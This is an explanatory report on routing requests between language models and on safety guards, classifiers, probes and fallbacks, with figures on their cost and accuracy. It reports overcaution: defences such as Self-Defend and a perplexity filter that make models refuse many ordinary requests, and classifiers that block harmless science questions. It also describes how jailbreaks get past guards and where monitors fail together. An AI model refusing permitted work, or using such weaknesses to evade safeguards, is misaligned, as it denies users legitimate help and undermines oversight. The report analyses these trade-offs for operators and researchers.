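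There is some evidence from ordinary routing that choosing a model by type of question captures much of the possible gain. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) compares 14 models on 294 questions of seven types. A perfect router would get 31 more questions right than the best single model, and using the best model for each type would get 19 of those 31. The best model for each type was chosen on the same questions used to score it, so a real operator would probably gain less.

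The model pools and training data differ too. SCRouter chooses among 12 open models and learned from about 27,000 requests with 144 scored answers each. The router in *False Floors* learned from roughly 300 requests for each HELM test, and most of its versions used simple word counts. A better-trained router might use information in the requests that this one missed.

The unseen requests also differ in how they are new. In SCRouter's main test, they come from new datasets but cover the same kinds of risk. For example, HarmBench replaces an earlier set of harmful requests. Bhatti and Vaddina remove entire categories from training, which is probably a harder test. SCRouter's test with one source left out is closer to theirs, because its 15 sources correspond to the six utility datasets and the nine kinds of security query, so leaving out the jailbreak source removes all the jailbreaks. SCRouter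 kept its lead over other routers in that test, but Zhang and colleagues again measured recovery from random choice.

### The comparison that would decide it

SCRouterBench contains nearly all the data needed to settle the question, since it records how every model answered every request at every length limit. A researcher could use the training data to choose the best single pairing of model and length limit for each level of cost, and also the best two pairings, one for requests the probe flags and one for the rest. Both would be fair baselines that require no new answers from the models.

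The researcher would then score them and SCRouter on the same test requests, first with a familiar mix and then with each kind of risk left out of training. The researcher should report compliance rates for the harmful requests separately from the stereotype and income questions, and should report measured energy instead of listed prices. The test should also include harmless requests that sound alarming, such as those in XSTest, which would need new answers from the 12 models.

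If the single pairing did as well as SCRouter at the same cost, an operator could drop the router and its encoder. If only the two pairings matched SCRouter, the operator could keep the probe and drop the predictors for 144 pairings. SCRouter would be worth its complexity only if it beat both alternatives. An operator that expects new kinds of harmful request would need to see it beat them on kinds left out of training.

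## Adding safety checks and counting their cost

A risk-aware router is meant to send each risky request to a suitable model. An operator could instead send every request to the small model and add a guard model, a separate classifier that checks requests or answers for harmful content and blocks what it flags.

In the running example, suppose a guard uses 0.3 units of energy per request, stops 80% of the harmful answers from whichever model it protects, and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests.

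| System | Harmful answers | Energy used (units) | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 50 | 2,000,000 | 0 |
| Small model | 200 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Small model with guard | 40 | 130,000 | 1,980 |
| Large model with guard | 10 | 2,030,000 | 1,980 |

The small model with a guard gives ten fewer harmful answers than the large model alone and uses 93.5% less energy. But the guard also blocks about 12 harmless requests for every harmful answer it stops.

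The same guard adds 30% to the small model's energy use but only 1.5% to the large one's. An operator willing to run a guard should therefore also compare the two models with the guard running. In that comparison, the small model still gives four times as many harmful answers as the large one.

These figures are invented, and real guards vary widely in cost, in how much harm they catch and in how often they block harmless requests.

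### Checking the request, the answer or the activations

A guard that checks requests reads only the prompt and outputs a probability of harm, often calculated from its scores for the words "safe" and "unsafe", so it uses nearly all its energy on reading. If the guard runs first, every user waits for it, but the model uses no energy answering blocked requests. Running the guard and the model at the same time shortens the wait but saves less energy.

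A check on the answer can catch harm that wasn't apparent in the prompt, but the guard has more text to process. If it waits for the complete answer, the user sees nothing until the model has finished. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster arrangement at Anthropic. An "exchange classifier" processes the prompt, then checks the answer a few tokens at a time as the model writes it, and can stop the answer partway. It keeps its earlier results so it doesn't reprocess the whole conversation at each check. It can also use the prompt to detect a harmful answer in coded language that would look innocent alone.

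The cheapest check uses numbers that the main model has already computed. As a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of values called activations. A linear probe multiplies each value by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w and b are learned, and σ is the function that RouteLLM uses to turn a score into a probability. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the probe needs about 2 × 46 × 4,096 = 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe adds no tokens and almost no delay. However, it needs access to the model's activations, which customers of a rented model rarely have. An operator that switches to a smaller model also has to train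 a new probe.

Training a probe is awkward because the labels cover whole conversations, while the probe gives a score after every token. A conversation that ends in weapon instructions may begin with an ordinary chemistry question. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens so one odd token doesn't trigger a block. In training, they also give most weight to the points where the probe is most confident of harm, so it isn't penalised for treating a harmless opening as harmless.

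In a test on about 7,000 jailbreak exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the probe did better than a separate classifier about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5, and almost as well as one built from Haiku 4.5. But it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

### Eleven defences on six models

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) compares 11 defences on six small open models. Most change the prompt or ask the model to check itself, so they need no separate guard. The researchers used harmful and harmless requests from XSTest and ordinary ones from Open Assistant, a collection of real chat requests. GPT-4o mini labelled the responses.

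The table gives the range across the six models for five of the defences. "Accepted" means the model didn't reject a harmful request, and the refusal columns count only full refusals.

| Defence | Harmful requests accepted | XSTest harmless requests refused | Ordinary requests refused | Energy, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5–31.5% | 0.4–8.0% | 1.6–2.8% | 1 |
| Self-Defend: examines the request before answering | 0–8.5% | 17.2–80.8% | 4.4–67.7% | 0.90–1.14 |
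| Self-Exam: reviews the finished answer | 7.5–25.6% | 4.8–21.6% | 3.2–5.9% | 1.02–1.12 |
| SmoothLLM: answers several altered copies of the request | 7.0–28.1% | 2.4–15.2% | 1.6–4.7% | 5.8–6.3 |
| Perplexity filter: blocks improbable wording | 7.0–28.0% | 11.6–20.4% | 42.9–44.9% | 1.07–1.10 |
| Self-Paraphrase: rewords the request first | 19.1–31.5% | 1.2–7.2% | 2.0–7.1% | 1.00–1.46 |

Five of the six models accepted the fewest harmful requests with Self-Defend, but largely because they refused more requests of every kind. With it, Mistral 7B accepted 1% of harmful requests and refused 67.7% of ordinary ones. Its score on school maths problems also fell from 55% to about 1%.

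Self-Defend looks best on Llama 3.1 8B, where it cut acceptance of harmful requests from 7.5% to 1.5% but raised refusals of ordinary requests from 1.6% to 4.4%. With 1,000 harmful and 99,000 harmless requests, it would prevent about 60 harmful answers and refuse about 2,770 more harmless requests. That is about 46 extra refusals for each harmful answer prevented, much worse than the 12 in the running example.

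SmoothLLM multiplied energy use by about six on every model. On Llama 3.1 8B it raised the average delay from 12.5 to 75.2 seconds, yet it didn't cut acceptance by more than four percentage points on any model. The test probably understates its benefit, because XSTest's harmful requests are plainly worded and SmoothLLM targets jailbreaks that depend on exact strings of characters. In the running example, SmoothLLM would raise the small model's energy use from 100,000 units to about 600,000.

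Refusal figures from Zhang and colleagues indicate that, at the setting they tested, an operator using the perplexity filter would turn away more than two in five ordinary requests and prevent hardly any harm. This is a reason not to use rule-based checks such as this filter as a default for general assistants, as they suggest, even though the filter preserves exam scores and costs little.

They also tested LlamaGuard, a guard model from Meta, citing its original 2023 version. It reduced acceptance by 7% to 20% on four models, but acceptance rose on the other two. Blocking answers can't raise acceptance, so chance variation in the answers or their labels must explain at least part of these changes. The largest reduction, on Llama 3.1 8B, was about three requests in 200. If a guard stopped only 7% to 20% of the small model's harmful answers in the running example, 160 to 186 would remain instead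 of 40.

Adding LlamaGuard changed the rate of full refusals on harmless XSTest requests by little more than a percentage point for Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. But when it was added to Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on health exam questions fell from 53% to 15%, while maths accuracy hardly changed. If blocked answers caused that fall, a low refusal rate in chat would be a poor guide to how the guard affects a medical service.

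### What a guard's tokens cost

LlamaGuard added about 580 to 720 input tokens per request, apparently mostly from the answer it had to read. Energy use stayed within about 4% of the undefended level. The difference may be this small because of the test setup. The speeds suggest that the servers handled one request at a time, which makes the energy used for writing text unusually high compared with reading it.

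On a busy server, batching reduces the energy needed to write each token, so the guard accounts for a larger share of the total. In the earlier worked example for Llama 3.1 70B, reading a token took about 60% as much energy as writing one. At that ratio, a guard as large as the model it protects would add about 80% to the energy of an average request in this test. A guard a third of that size would add a little under 30%, close to the 0.3 units assumed in the running example. A guard that read only the request would use less energy.

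### Using a large guard only for hard cases

Large guards are usually more accurate, so operators must choose between small and large guards, just as they do with the models the guards protect. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a router to choose between the 1-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3. In one example, a user asks how to dispose of a body in the video game *Hitman*. The small guard flags the exchange as harmful, but the large one correctly passes it.

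The researchers label a training example as hard if the small guard gets it wrong and the large one gets it right. Hard examples are scarce, so they add seven paraphrases of each training example. They then train a small neural network, the router, to recognise hard examples from the small guard's final activations. The small guard already computes these activations, so the router adds little computation.

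They measure accuracy with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that the guard flags). A guard with 70% precision and 70% recall has an F1 of 0.70.

| Choice of guard, WildGuardMix test | F1 | Cases sent to the large guard |
|---|---|---|
| Small guard only | 0.670 | 0% |
| Large guard only | 0.705 | 100% |
| Perfect choice between them | 0.810 | 5.1% |

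Choosing perfectly between the two guards beats using the large one alone because the small one is sometimes right where the large one is wrong. That choice requires knowing the correct labels, so its accuracy is an upper limit that SafeRoute does not reach. Lee and colleagues report that their trained router comes close to the large guard's accuracy, with less added delay than methods that consult the large guard whenever the small one is unsure.

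In the same test, the router identified hard cases with an F1 score of 0.54, compared with 0.29 for the basic uncertainty method. A score of 0.54 could mean that the router found 54% of the hard cases and that 54% of the cases it sent to the large guard were hard. Uncertainty is a weaker guide because it doesn't indicate whether the large guard would do better.

If computation is proportional to parameters, sending 5.1% of cases to the large guard would use 1 + 0.051 × 8 = 1.4 units, about 82% less than the 8 units needed to use it every time. Sending 20% would use 2.6 units.

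### A guard built from very small classifiers

*Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (Hassan, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller guard, BAGEL. It has nine classifiers of 86 million parameters, each trained on a different dataset of attacks. For each prompt, a small router picks one classifier, and the system adds two more at random and averages their scores. The three classifiers and the router have 324 million parameters in total.

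The researchers compared BAGEL with other guards on five datasets that they had not used for training.

| Guard | Parameters | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL with router | 324 million | 32.5% | 28.8% | 0.772 |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 2 billion | 43.1% | 6.8% | 0.717 |
| StruQ, adapted as a detector | 7 billion | 6.5% | 73.2% | 0.880 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Not public | 52.8% | 8.9% | 0.631 |

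The F1 scores are misleading here because 79% of the test prompts are harmful. A guard that flagged every prompt would score 0.886, higher than any guard in the table. In the running example, where 1% of requests are harmful, BAGEL would block about 28,500 harmless requests and ShieldGemma about 6,700 if their error rates stayed the same.

Ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms, since at least 19% of the harmless test prompts were designed to resemble jailbreaks. An operator could also reduce false alarms by raising BAGEL's threshold, but BAGEL already misses a third of harmful prompts and would then miss more.

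Hassan and colleagues didn't measure energy, but one Nvidia A100 GPU ran about 197 prompts a second through a classifier. If the GPU drew 400 watts, each classifier would use about 2 joules per prompt. All three would use about 6 joules, and the router would add a little more. The 70B model in the earlier worked example used 256 joules for a complete answer.

Protecting against a new type of attack can also take only one more classifier. After the researchers trained one on WildJailbreak prompts, F1 on a separate WildJailbreak test rose from 0.70 to 0.92 when the router used a single classifier per prompt. Long conversations are harder to classify. When each multi-turn conversation was entered as a single input and cut to 512 tokens, all nine original classifiers together missed 15.5% of attacks and flagged 50.8% of harmless conversations.

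### Anthropic's classifiers from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives unusually detailed figures for guards meant for a large commercial service. It reports that the first version, described in 2025, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. That version also raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

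Cunningham and colleagues then compared a rebuilt version of that system with three newer designs. Testers tried to find jailbreaks that worked on many questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got substantially detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Guard's computation, older system = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Requests refused in service |
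|---|---|---|---|
| Older system: separate checks on request and answer | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

(The 0.073% is for the rebuilt system at its new thresholds, so it doesn't replace the 0.38 points published for the original.)

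In the last design, a probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's. Because the first stage doesn't refuse anything, its false alarms add computation but don't block users. In the preceding design, a small classifier did the screening and accounted for 77% of the guard's computation. Replacing it with a probe eliminates nearly all of that screening computation. Newer models and software also reduced computation. The updated larger classifier alone used a third as much as the original exchange classifier.

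If the older system added 23.7%, one using 3.5% as much would add about 0.8%. Anthropic gives roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4, a large model. The percentage would be higher for a small model, because its answers use less energy. If each classifier check used as much energy as an answer from the small model in the running example, checking 5.5% of requests would add 0.055 units per request, well below the assumed 0.3.

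The evidence that the last design is safer is weaker than the evidence that it is cheaper. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the older system's rate, they would have found between three and four on average, but would still have had about a one in nine chance of finding one or none. The two systems also protected different Claude models, and the rewards for testers changed.

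The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in which the classifiers ran without blocking anyone. In the running example, that rate would block about 50 harmless requests instead of 1,980. But these classifiers detect only requests for help with a few kinds of weapon, which most conversations never involve. A guard that also covered fraud, harassment and self-harm would have to classify many more ambiguous requests and would probably block more harmless ones.

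A guard with a low average false-positive rate can still block some groups of users often. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first version, gives false-positive rates of 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26.05% on those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Larger classifiers generally had lower false-positive rates at the same level of robustness, so an operator that picks the cheapest guard may wrongly block more questions from its scientific users.

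A similar pattern appeared in 2026 with Claude Fable 5, where a blocked request can pass to another model. The Batch's *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that counting blocked questions as failures lowered the overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, it lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56%, which implies that the classifiers blocked at least 37% of the questions.

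Anthropic warns in its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 that its classifiers will still block some harmless or borderline uses, because it chose a wider safety margin for the model's stronger hacking abilities. False alarms can also cost customers money, because Anthropic charges for some requests it blocks before any output, including those its biology classifier stops. It says false positives are rarest in the categories it charges for.

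### When the guard and the model fail together

The count of 40 harmful answers in the running example is based on the guard stopping 80% of the harmful answers the small model actually gives. A guard's published catch rate usually comes from a general test set, which also includes many requests the small model would have refused anyway, and catching those prevents no harm.

Suppose the guard catches 800 of the 1,000 harmful requests, and the small model complies with 200. If the two fail independently, the guard misses a fifth of those 200, leaving 40. If it misses exactly the requests that the model complies with, all 200 harmful answers reach users, and the operator has spent 30,000 units and blocked 1,980 harmless requests for nothing. Between these cases,

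share that get past both = c × g + r × √(c(1 − c) × g(1 − g))

where c is the model's compliance rate, g is the share of harmful requests that the guard misses, and r is the correlation between the two kinds of failure. With c and g both at 20%, the number of harmful answers is 40 + 160r.

| Correlation between failures | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 0.06 | 50 |
| 0.125 | 60 |
| 0.3 | 88 |
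| 0.5 | 120 |
| 1 | 200 |

A correlation of about 0.06 between the model's failures and the guard's removes the advantage over the large model alone, and a correlation above 0.125 exceeds a margin of ten extra harmful answers. Some correlation seems likely, because a request that hides its purpose well can mislead both the model and the guard. Training the two on similar data could strengthen it. Shared failures could explain LlamaGuard's poor results in the comparison of 11 defences, but so could the guard being old or weak.

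Combining different kinds of check can help. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of two separate classifiers were more strongly correlated than those of a classifier and a probe. Combining the probe with the Haiku 4.5 classifier let through fewer attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less computation. They tuned the weights on the test data, which inflates the results for every combination, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the classifier.

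That result concerns two checks failing together, and a probe could still fail on the same requests as the model whose activations it reads. But Li and Harris found that a model can detect harm internally and still answer, so a probe might catch some requests that the model fails to refuse.

An operator can avoid estimating the correlation by collecting harmful answers from its own small model and counting how many the guard stops. In the running example, the guard has to stop 75% of them to match the large model, or 70% to stay within the margin of ten.

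## What deployed systems do

OpenAI and Anthropic both run services that can switch models depending on the subject of a request. OpenAI has moved conversations with people in distress to models it considered better at handling them. Anthropic passes requests about hacking and dangerous biology to a less capable model. Neither company introduced these switches to save energy, and OpenAI's general router probably increased the company's energy use. Except where noted, the figures below come from the companies' own tests.

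### OpenAI's GPT-5 router

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 as a group of models under one name. A router in ChatGPT sent each request to a fast, cheap model or to a slower one that reasons before it answers. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called the old menu of models a "very confusing mess".

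Many users disliked the replacement. Some missed older models they had treated as friends or therapists, others resented losing control over which model they got, and some suspected OpenAI of misleading them. OpenAI responded by restoring GPT-4o, its main earlier model, for some paying users. It also said it had fixed faults in the routing.

GPT-5's router sent more work to expensive models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, Altman said soon after the launch that use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to Plus, a paid plan.

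It isn't clear how many requests those percentages represent, so they can't be converted directly into energy. In simulations of other large models, Oviedo and colleagues found a median of 0.31 Wh for a fast answer and 3.91 Wh for a reasoning answer. If those figures applied here and the percentages were shares of requests, average energy per request would have risen by more than 60% for free users and roughly doubled for Plus subscribers.

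Most people had been getting the fast model, so the router could move many more requests from the fast model to the large one than the other way. A router can use less energy than sending every request to the large model and still use more than the service it replaces.

### Moving people in distress to another model

OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) that it would soon use the router for safety as well. When ChatGPT detected signs of acute distress, it would pass the conversation to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. OpenAI said it would do this because reasoning models follow its safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

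By the end of the month, OpenAI was testing a broader version. In a statement that Willison (2025) posted on his blog, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that ChatGPT could switch models for individual messages when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", and would tell users which model was active if they asked.

The Decoder pointed out that users who didn't ask could easily miss the change. The German technology site heise said in *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* that it was unclear how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger a switch. As background, the article described lawsuits accusing ChatGPT of helping a teenager take his own life.

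OpenAI soon switched many of these conversations to GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, so that help would arrive sooner. The change, described in an October document (OpenAI, 2025), applied to people who were using a non-reasoning model or leaving the choice to the router. OpenAI had updated Instant that month to handle such conversations better.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives scores for both versions of Instant and for the reasoning model. The table converts these scores to the share of answers that broke OpenAI's rules.

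| Test | GPT-5 Instant, August | GPT-5 Instant, October | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health (delusions, psychosis, mania) | 74.9% | 5.6% | 53.4% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 31.2% | 1.4% | 18.8% |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 10.7% | 10.7% | 4.1% |
| Self-harm, requests for instructions | 14.2% | 5.7% | 2.1% |

Many of these hard cases are long conversations in which an earlier model had already behaved badly, so the rates in ordinary use are far lower. Small differences also mean little, because another OpenAI addendum lists the two mental health figures for Instant as 72.7% and 7.4%.

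The reasoning model did better on all four tests than the version of Instant most people used in September, so the original plan made sense. By October, Instant was much better on mental health and emotional reliance but still worse on self-harm. Sending everyone in distress to Instant therefore probably helped people with delusions but may have been worse for people planning to hurt themselves. It was also cheaper, so the more careful model doesn't always use more energy.

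### The December 2025 rollback

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatic switching to a reasoning model for free users and subscribers to Go, a plan that cost $5 a month. They now got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking themselves. Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept automatic switching.

OpenAI told *WIRED*, which first reported the change, that these users preferred the standard chat experience. An unnamed source said the reason was that the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users, because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* describes the change as a way to save money. All three reasons may have contributed, but OpenAI did not present the change as a way to save energy.

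The rollback also ended the special handling of distress for free and Go users. OpenAI justified this by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant now scored better on safety tests. The *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the scores, again converted here to the share of answers that broke OpenAI's rules.

| Test | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 11.7% | 0.5% | 8.5% |
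| Self-harm | 7.5% | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| Emotional reliance | 5.5% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| Illicit activity | 14.7% | 17.3% | 4.7% |
| Harassment | 16.4% | 23.0% | 14.1% |
| Hate | 10.3% | 19.8% | 7.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 2.4% | 12.2% | 2.5% |

The justification holds for mental health, where GPT-5.2 Instant did better than both other models. It is weaker for self-harm, because GPT-5.2 Instant improved only slightly on the old Instant and still failed more often than the reasoning model, which free users would no longer reach automatically.

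GPT-5.2 Instant handled requests for harmful content worse than both its predecessor and the reasoning model, Thinking. OpenAI attributes some of the jailbreak failures to grading errors but accepts that the rest seem to be a real decline, mainly on illicit activity. The general router would have sent some of these requests to Thinking. Based on the test scores, Instant would give 126 more answers that broke the rules than Thinking for every 1,000 illicit requests as hard as those in the test.

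Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the actual increase, because the company hasn't published how many harmful requests the router sent to each model. The system card also has no test of needless refusals, although it mentions that GPT-5.2 Instant refuses fewer requests for sexual text.

Answers to harmless questions can also be worse. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI uses to grade quality and safety, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 63.3% and GPT-5.2 Instant scored 47.6%. On HealthBench Consensus, a version of the test, they were almost equal, at 94.5% and 94.4%. A free user with a complicated medical question may therefore get a less complete answer than they would have with the router, though not necessarily a dangerous one.

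### ChatGPT in late 2026

During 2026, OpenAI largely replaced switching between models with a choice of how long one model reasons. With GPT-5.5, paying users could turn off automatic switching. In August, OpenAI began using a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for both instant and reasoned answers on the Plus and Pro plans.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page from October 2026, describes ChatGPT after the upgrade to GPT-6. Paying users choose a level between Instant and Extra High, with the available levels depending on their plan. The same model, GPT-6 Sol, answers at every level. On Plus and Pro, ChatGPT no longer moves hard questions from Instant to a higher level, but companies on the Business plan still have a setting that allows this.

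Free and Go users get a smaller model called Luna. (The help page names GPT-5.6 Luna, while OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* name GPT-6 Luna.) Their Think button makes Luna reason for longer but doesn't switch to a stronger model, according to The Decoder, so OpenAI has in effect chosen one small model for everything these users do.

Paying users can still be switched to a different model when they reach a usage limit. For example, a subscriber on the $200 Pro plan who uses up the week's allowance of GPT-6 Pro is moved to GPT-5.6 Thinking. A limit like this controls costs without routing each request individually. But the switch doesn't depend on how risky a request is, so anyone who wants the other model can reach it by using up the allowance.

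It is harder to tell what happens to sensitive conversations. The October help page states that "ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety", but doesn't specify which subjects trigger a switch or which model ChatGPT switches to. By November, OpenAI had removed that sentence and the surrounding explanation of automatic switching. The safety switch may still exist, since OpenAI may only have shortened the page.

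### Anthropic's fallbacks

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by distillation. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that flagged requests would go to a fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable, which would answer them instead of Fable 5 refusing.

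Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that the classifiers would catch some harmless requests, because it had chosen broad rules to release the model sooner. It reported fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions, counting both justified and mistaken ones.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains the fallback to Opus 4.8 by saying that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic's tests partly support this. The model underlying Fable 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks such as exploit development when tested without the classifiers, but Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 with them. The fallback therefore removed most of the new model's extra danger, but users could still get whatever help Opus 4.8 would give.

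Some customers resented paying for one model and getting another. Constellation Research, a technology analysis firm, described a backlash and quoted Anthropic's assurance that users would see a notice whenever the model changed.

Many of the false alarms were on biology questions, because Anthropic blocked almost all of them when it launched Fable 5. In August, the company rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. Users could then ask Fable 5 about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework with far fewer interruptions.

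Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests (those with both legitimate and dangerous uses), but it doesn't report what share the classifier misses. The 85% figure is good evidence of fewer needless fallbacks, but it doesn't show whether dangerous requests now reach Fable 5 more often.

### Which requests fall back now

The rules depend on both the subject and the model. The table shows which model answers a flagged request, based on Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* as they stood in autumn 2026.

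| Subject | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive hacking | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Building frontier language models | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Extracting the model's reasoning, a form of distillation | An Opus model | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

The biology row reflects each model's capability. Anthropic considers Opus 5 less able than Fable 5 to carry out long, original research, so Opus 5 answers these biology questions itself, with safeguards similar to Opus 4.8's. Opus 5.5 is more capable, so Anthropic gave it classifiers like Fable 5's. Any fallback model has its own safeguards and may also refuse.

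The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web pages and stored memories, so text the user didn't write can trigger a fallback. If the user turns off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

Switching is off by default for developers who connect their own software to Claude. Until they set up a fallback, a flagged request returns a refusal with a success status code and a reason for stopping. A developer who checks only the status code could easily mistake the refusal for a normal answer.

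Customers can also pay twice when a request falls back to another model. At launch, Anthropic did not charge for a request that Fable 5 refused before writing anything. It now charges for these refusals in every category in the table except hacking, to make repeated probing of the classifiers expensive. If a classifier stops an answer partway, the customer pays for the tokens up to that point.

Anthropic charges for the fallback answer separately, at the second model's price. The second model has no stored record of the conversation and must process it all again, so Anthropic gives a credit for the extra cost. The reprocessing still uses electricity, so a fallback late in a long conversation could use more energy than having the second model answer from the start.

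### Flagged requests in Codex

OpenAI uses a similar fallback in Codex, its coding tool. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its own risk framework. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors look for suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking.

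OpenAI expected this to affect a very small share of traffic and warned that the monitors would sometimes flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, but it gave no false-positive rate. Mistakes are hard to avoid because, as OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out, a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from the code's owner or from an attacker.

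A developer who loses access to GPT-5.3-Codex can regain it by joining the Trusted Access programme, which requires individuals to verify their identity. OpenAI also asks users to report mistaken rerouting, but at first only a test version of one Codex program showed a notice when a user was rerouted. The other programs were due to follow within days. Until then, some developers could have received weaker answers without knowing why.

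### Why the switches go in opposite directions

OpenAI's distress routing was meant to select a more careful model, while the Codex and Fable 5 fallbacks use a less capable one. Both can reduce harm because different kinds of answer are dangerous in each case. A model may harm a person with delusions by agreeing with them or missing the warning signs, so the operator wants the model least likely to respond badly. Someone planning a cyberattack benefits from a correct and detailed answer, so a weaker model limits the damage even when it fails to refuse.

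Some requests belong to both groups. If a suicidal person asks how toxic a drug is, a classifier for dangerous biology might send the question to a less capable model, even though the person needs the model that best recognises distress. An operator that uses both kinds of switch has to decide which takes priority.

### How much changes after one flag

In the system that Turley described, a sensitive message affects only the answer to that message. With Anthropic's fallback, the conversation stays on the second model until the user switches back. Even then, the original request may trigger another fallback because it is still part of the conversation. In Codex, OpenAI's checks initially applied to whole accounts, but the company planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

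The fallback model can therefore answer a much larger share of requests than the classifiers flag. Suppose every Claude session has ten requests, and 5% of sessions have one flagged request, which is equally likely to be any of the ten. Only 0.5% of requests are flagged, but if nobody switches back, the fallback model answers 2.75% of all requests. An operator that counts only flagged requests would miss most of the change in quality and energy use.

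The figures OpenAI and Anthropic publish don't show how safe their services that combine models are overall. OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 report test results for each model separately, but give no rate of harmful answers or needless refusals for ChatGPT with routing. Anthropic reports how well Fable 5 does on cyber tasks when it can fall back to another model, and how often it falls back, but its figure for sessions doesn't separate mistaken fallbacks from justified ones.

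An operator that copies the fallback design to save energy also has to consider how often the second model refuses. In the running example, suppose a guard catches 800 of the 1,000 harmful requests before the large model answers. If the guard blocks them, the large model gives about 10 harmful answers to the remaining 200. If the guard instead passes them to the small model, which complies with 20% of them, users get another 160 harmful answers, for a total of 170, more than three times the 50 that the large model would give with no guard.

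Both companies use fallbacks in subjects such as advanced hacking. The large model's harmful answers may be much more dangerous than the fallback's in these subjects, so the fallback could still do less damage than having no guard.

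## Testing a cheaper system before and after release

Published tests rarely cover an operator's exact models, settings and users, so the operator has to run its own. It should make the main decisions, such as the margin and the set of prompts, before it sees any results, because afterwards it could too easily choose ones that the cheaper system happens to pass.

### Fix the comparison system and the margin

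The operator first records which system the cheaper one must match. This is usually the system already in use, including its guard, system prompt and settings. If the cheaper system uses a router, the comparison should also include the best fixed model.

Next, the operator sets the largest increase in harm it will accept, overall and for each category. In the running example, 1,000 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, so a margin of ten extra harmful answers equals one percentage point in the compliance rate.

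The operator needs a non-inferiority test, which the cheaper system passes only if the upper confidence limit on its increase in harm is below the margin. Finding no significant difference between the systems isn't enough, because a small test can easily miss a real increase. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of bias in automated judges, describes such a result from 400 examples as "no evidence of effect", not "no effect".

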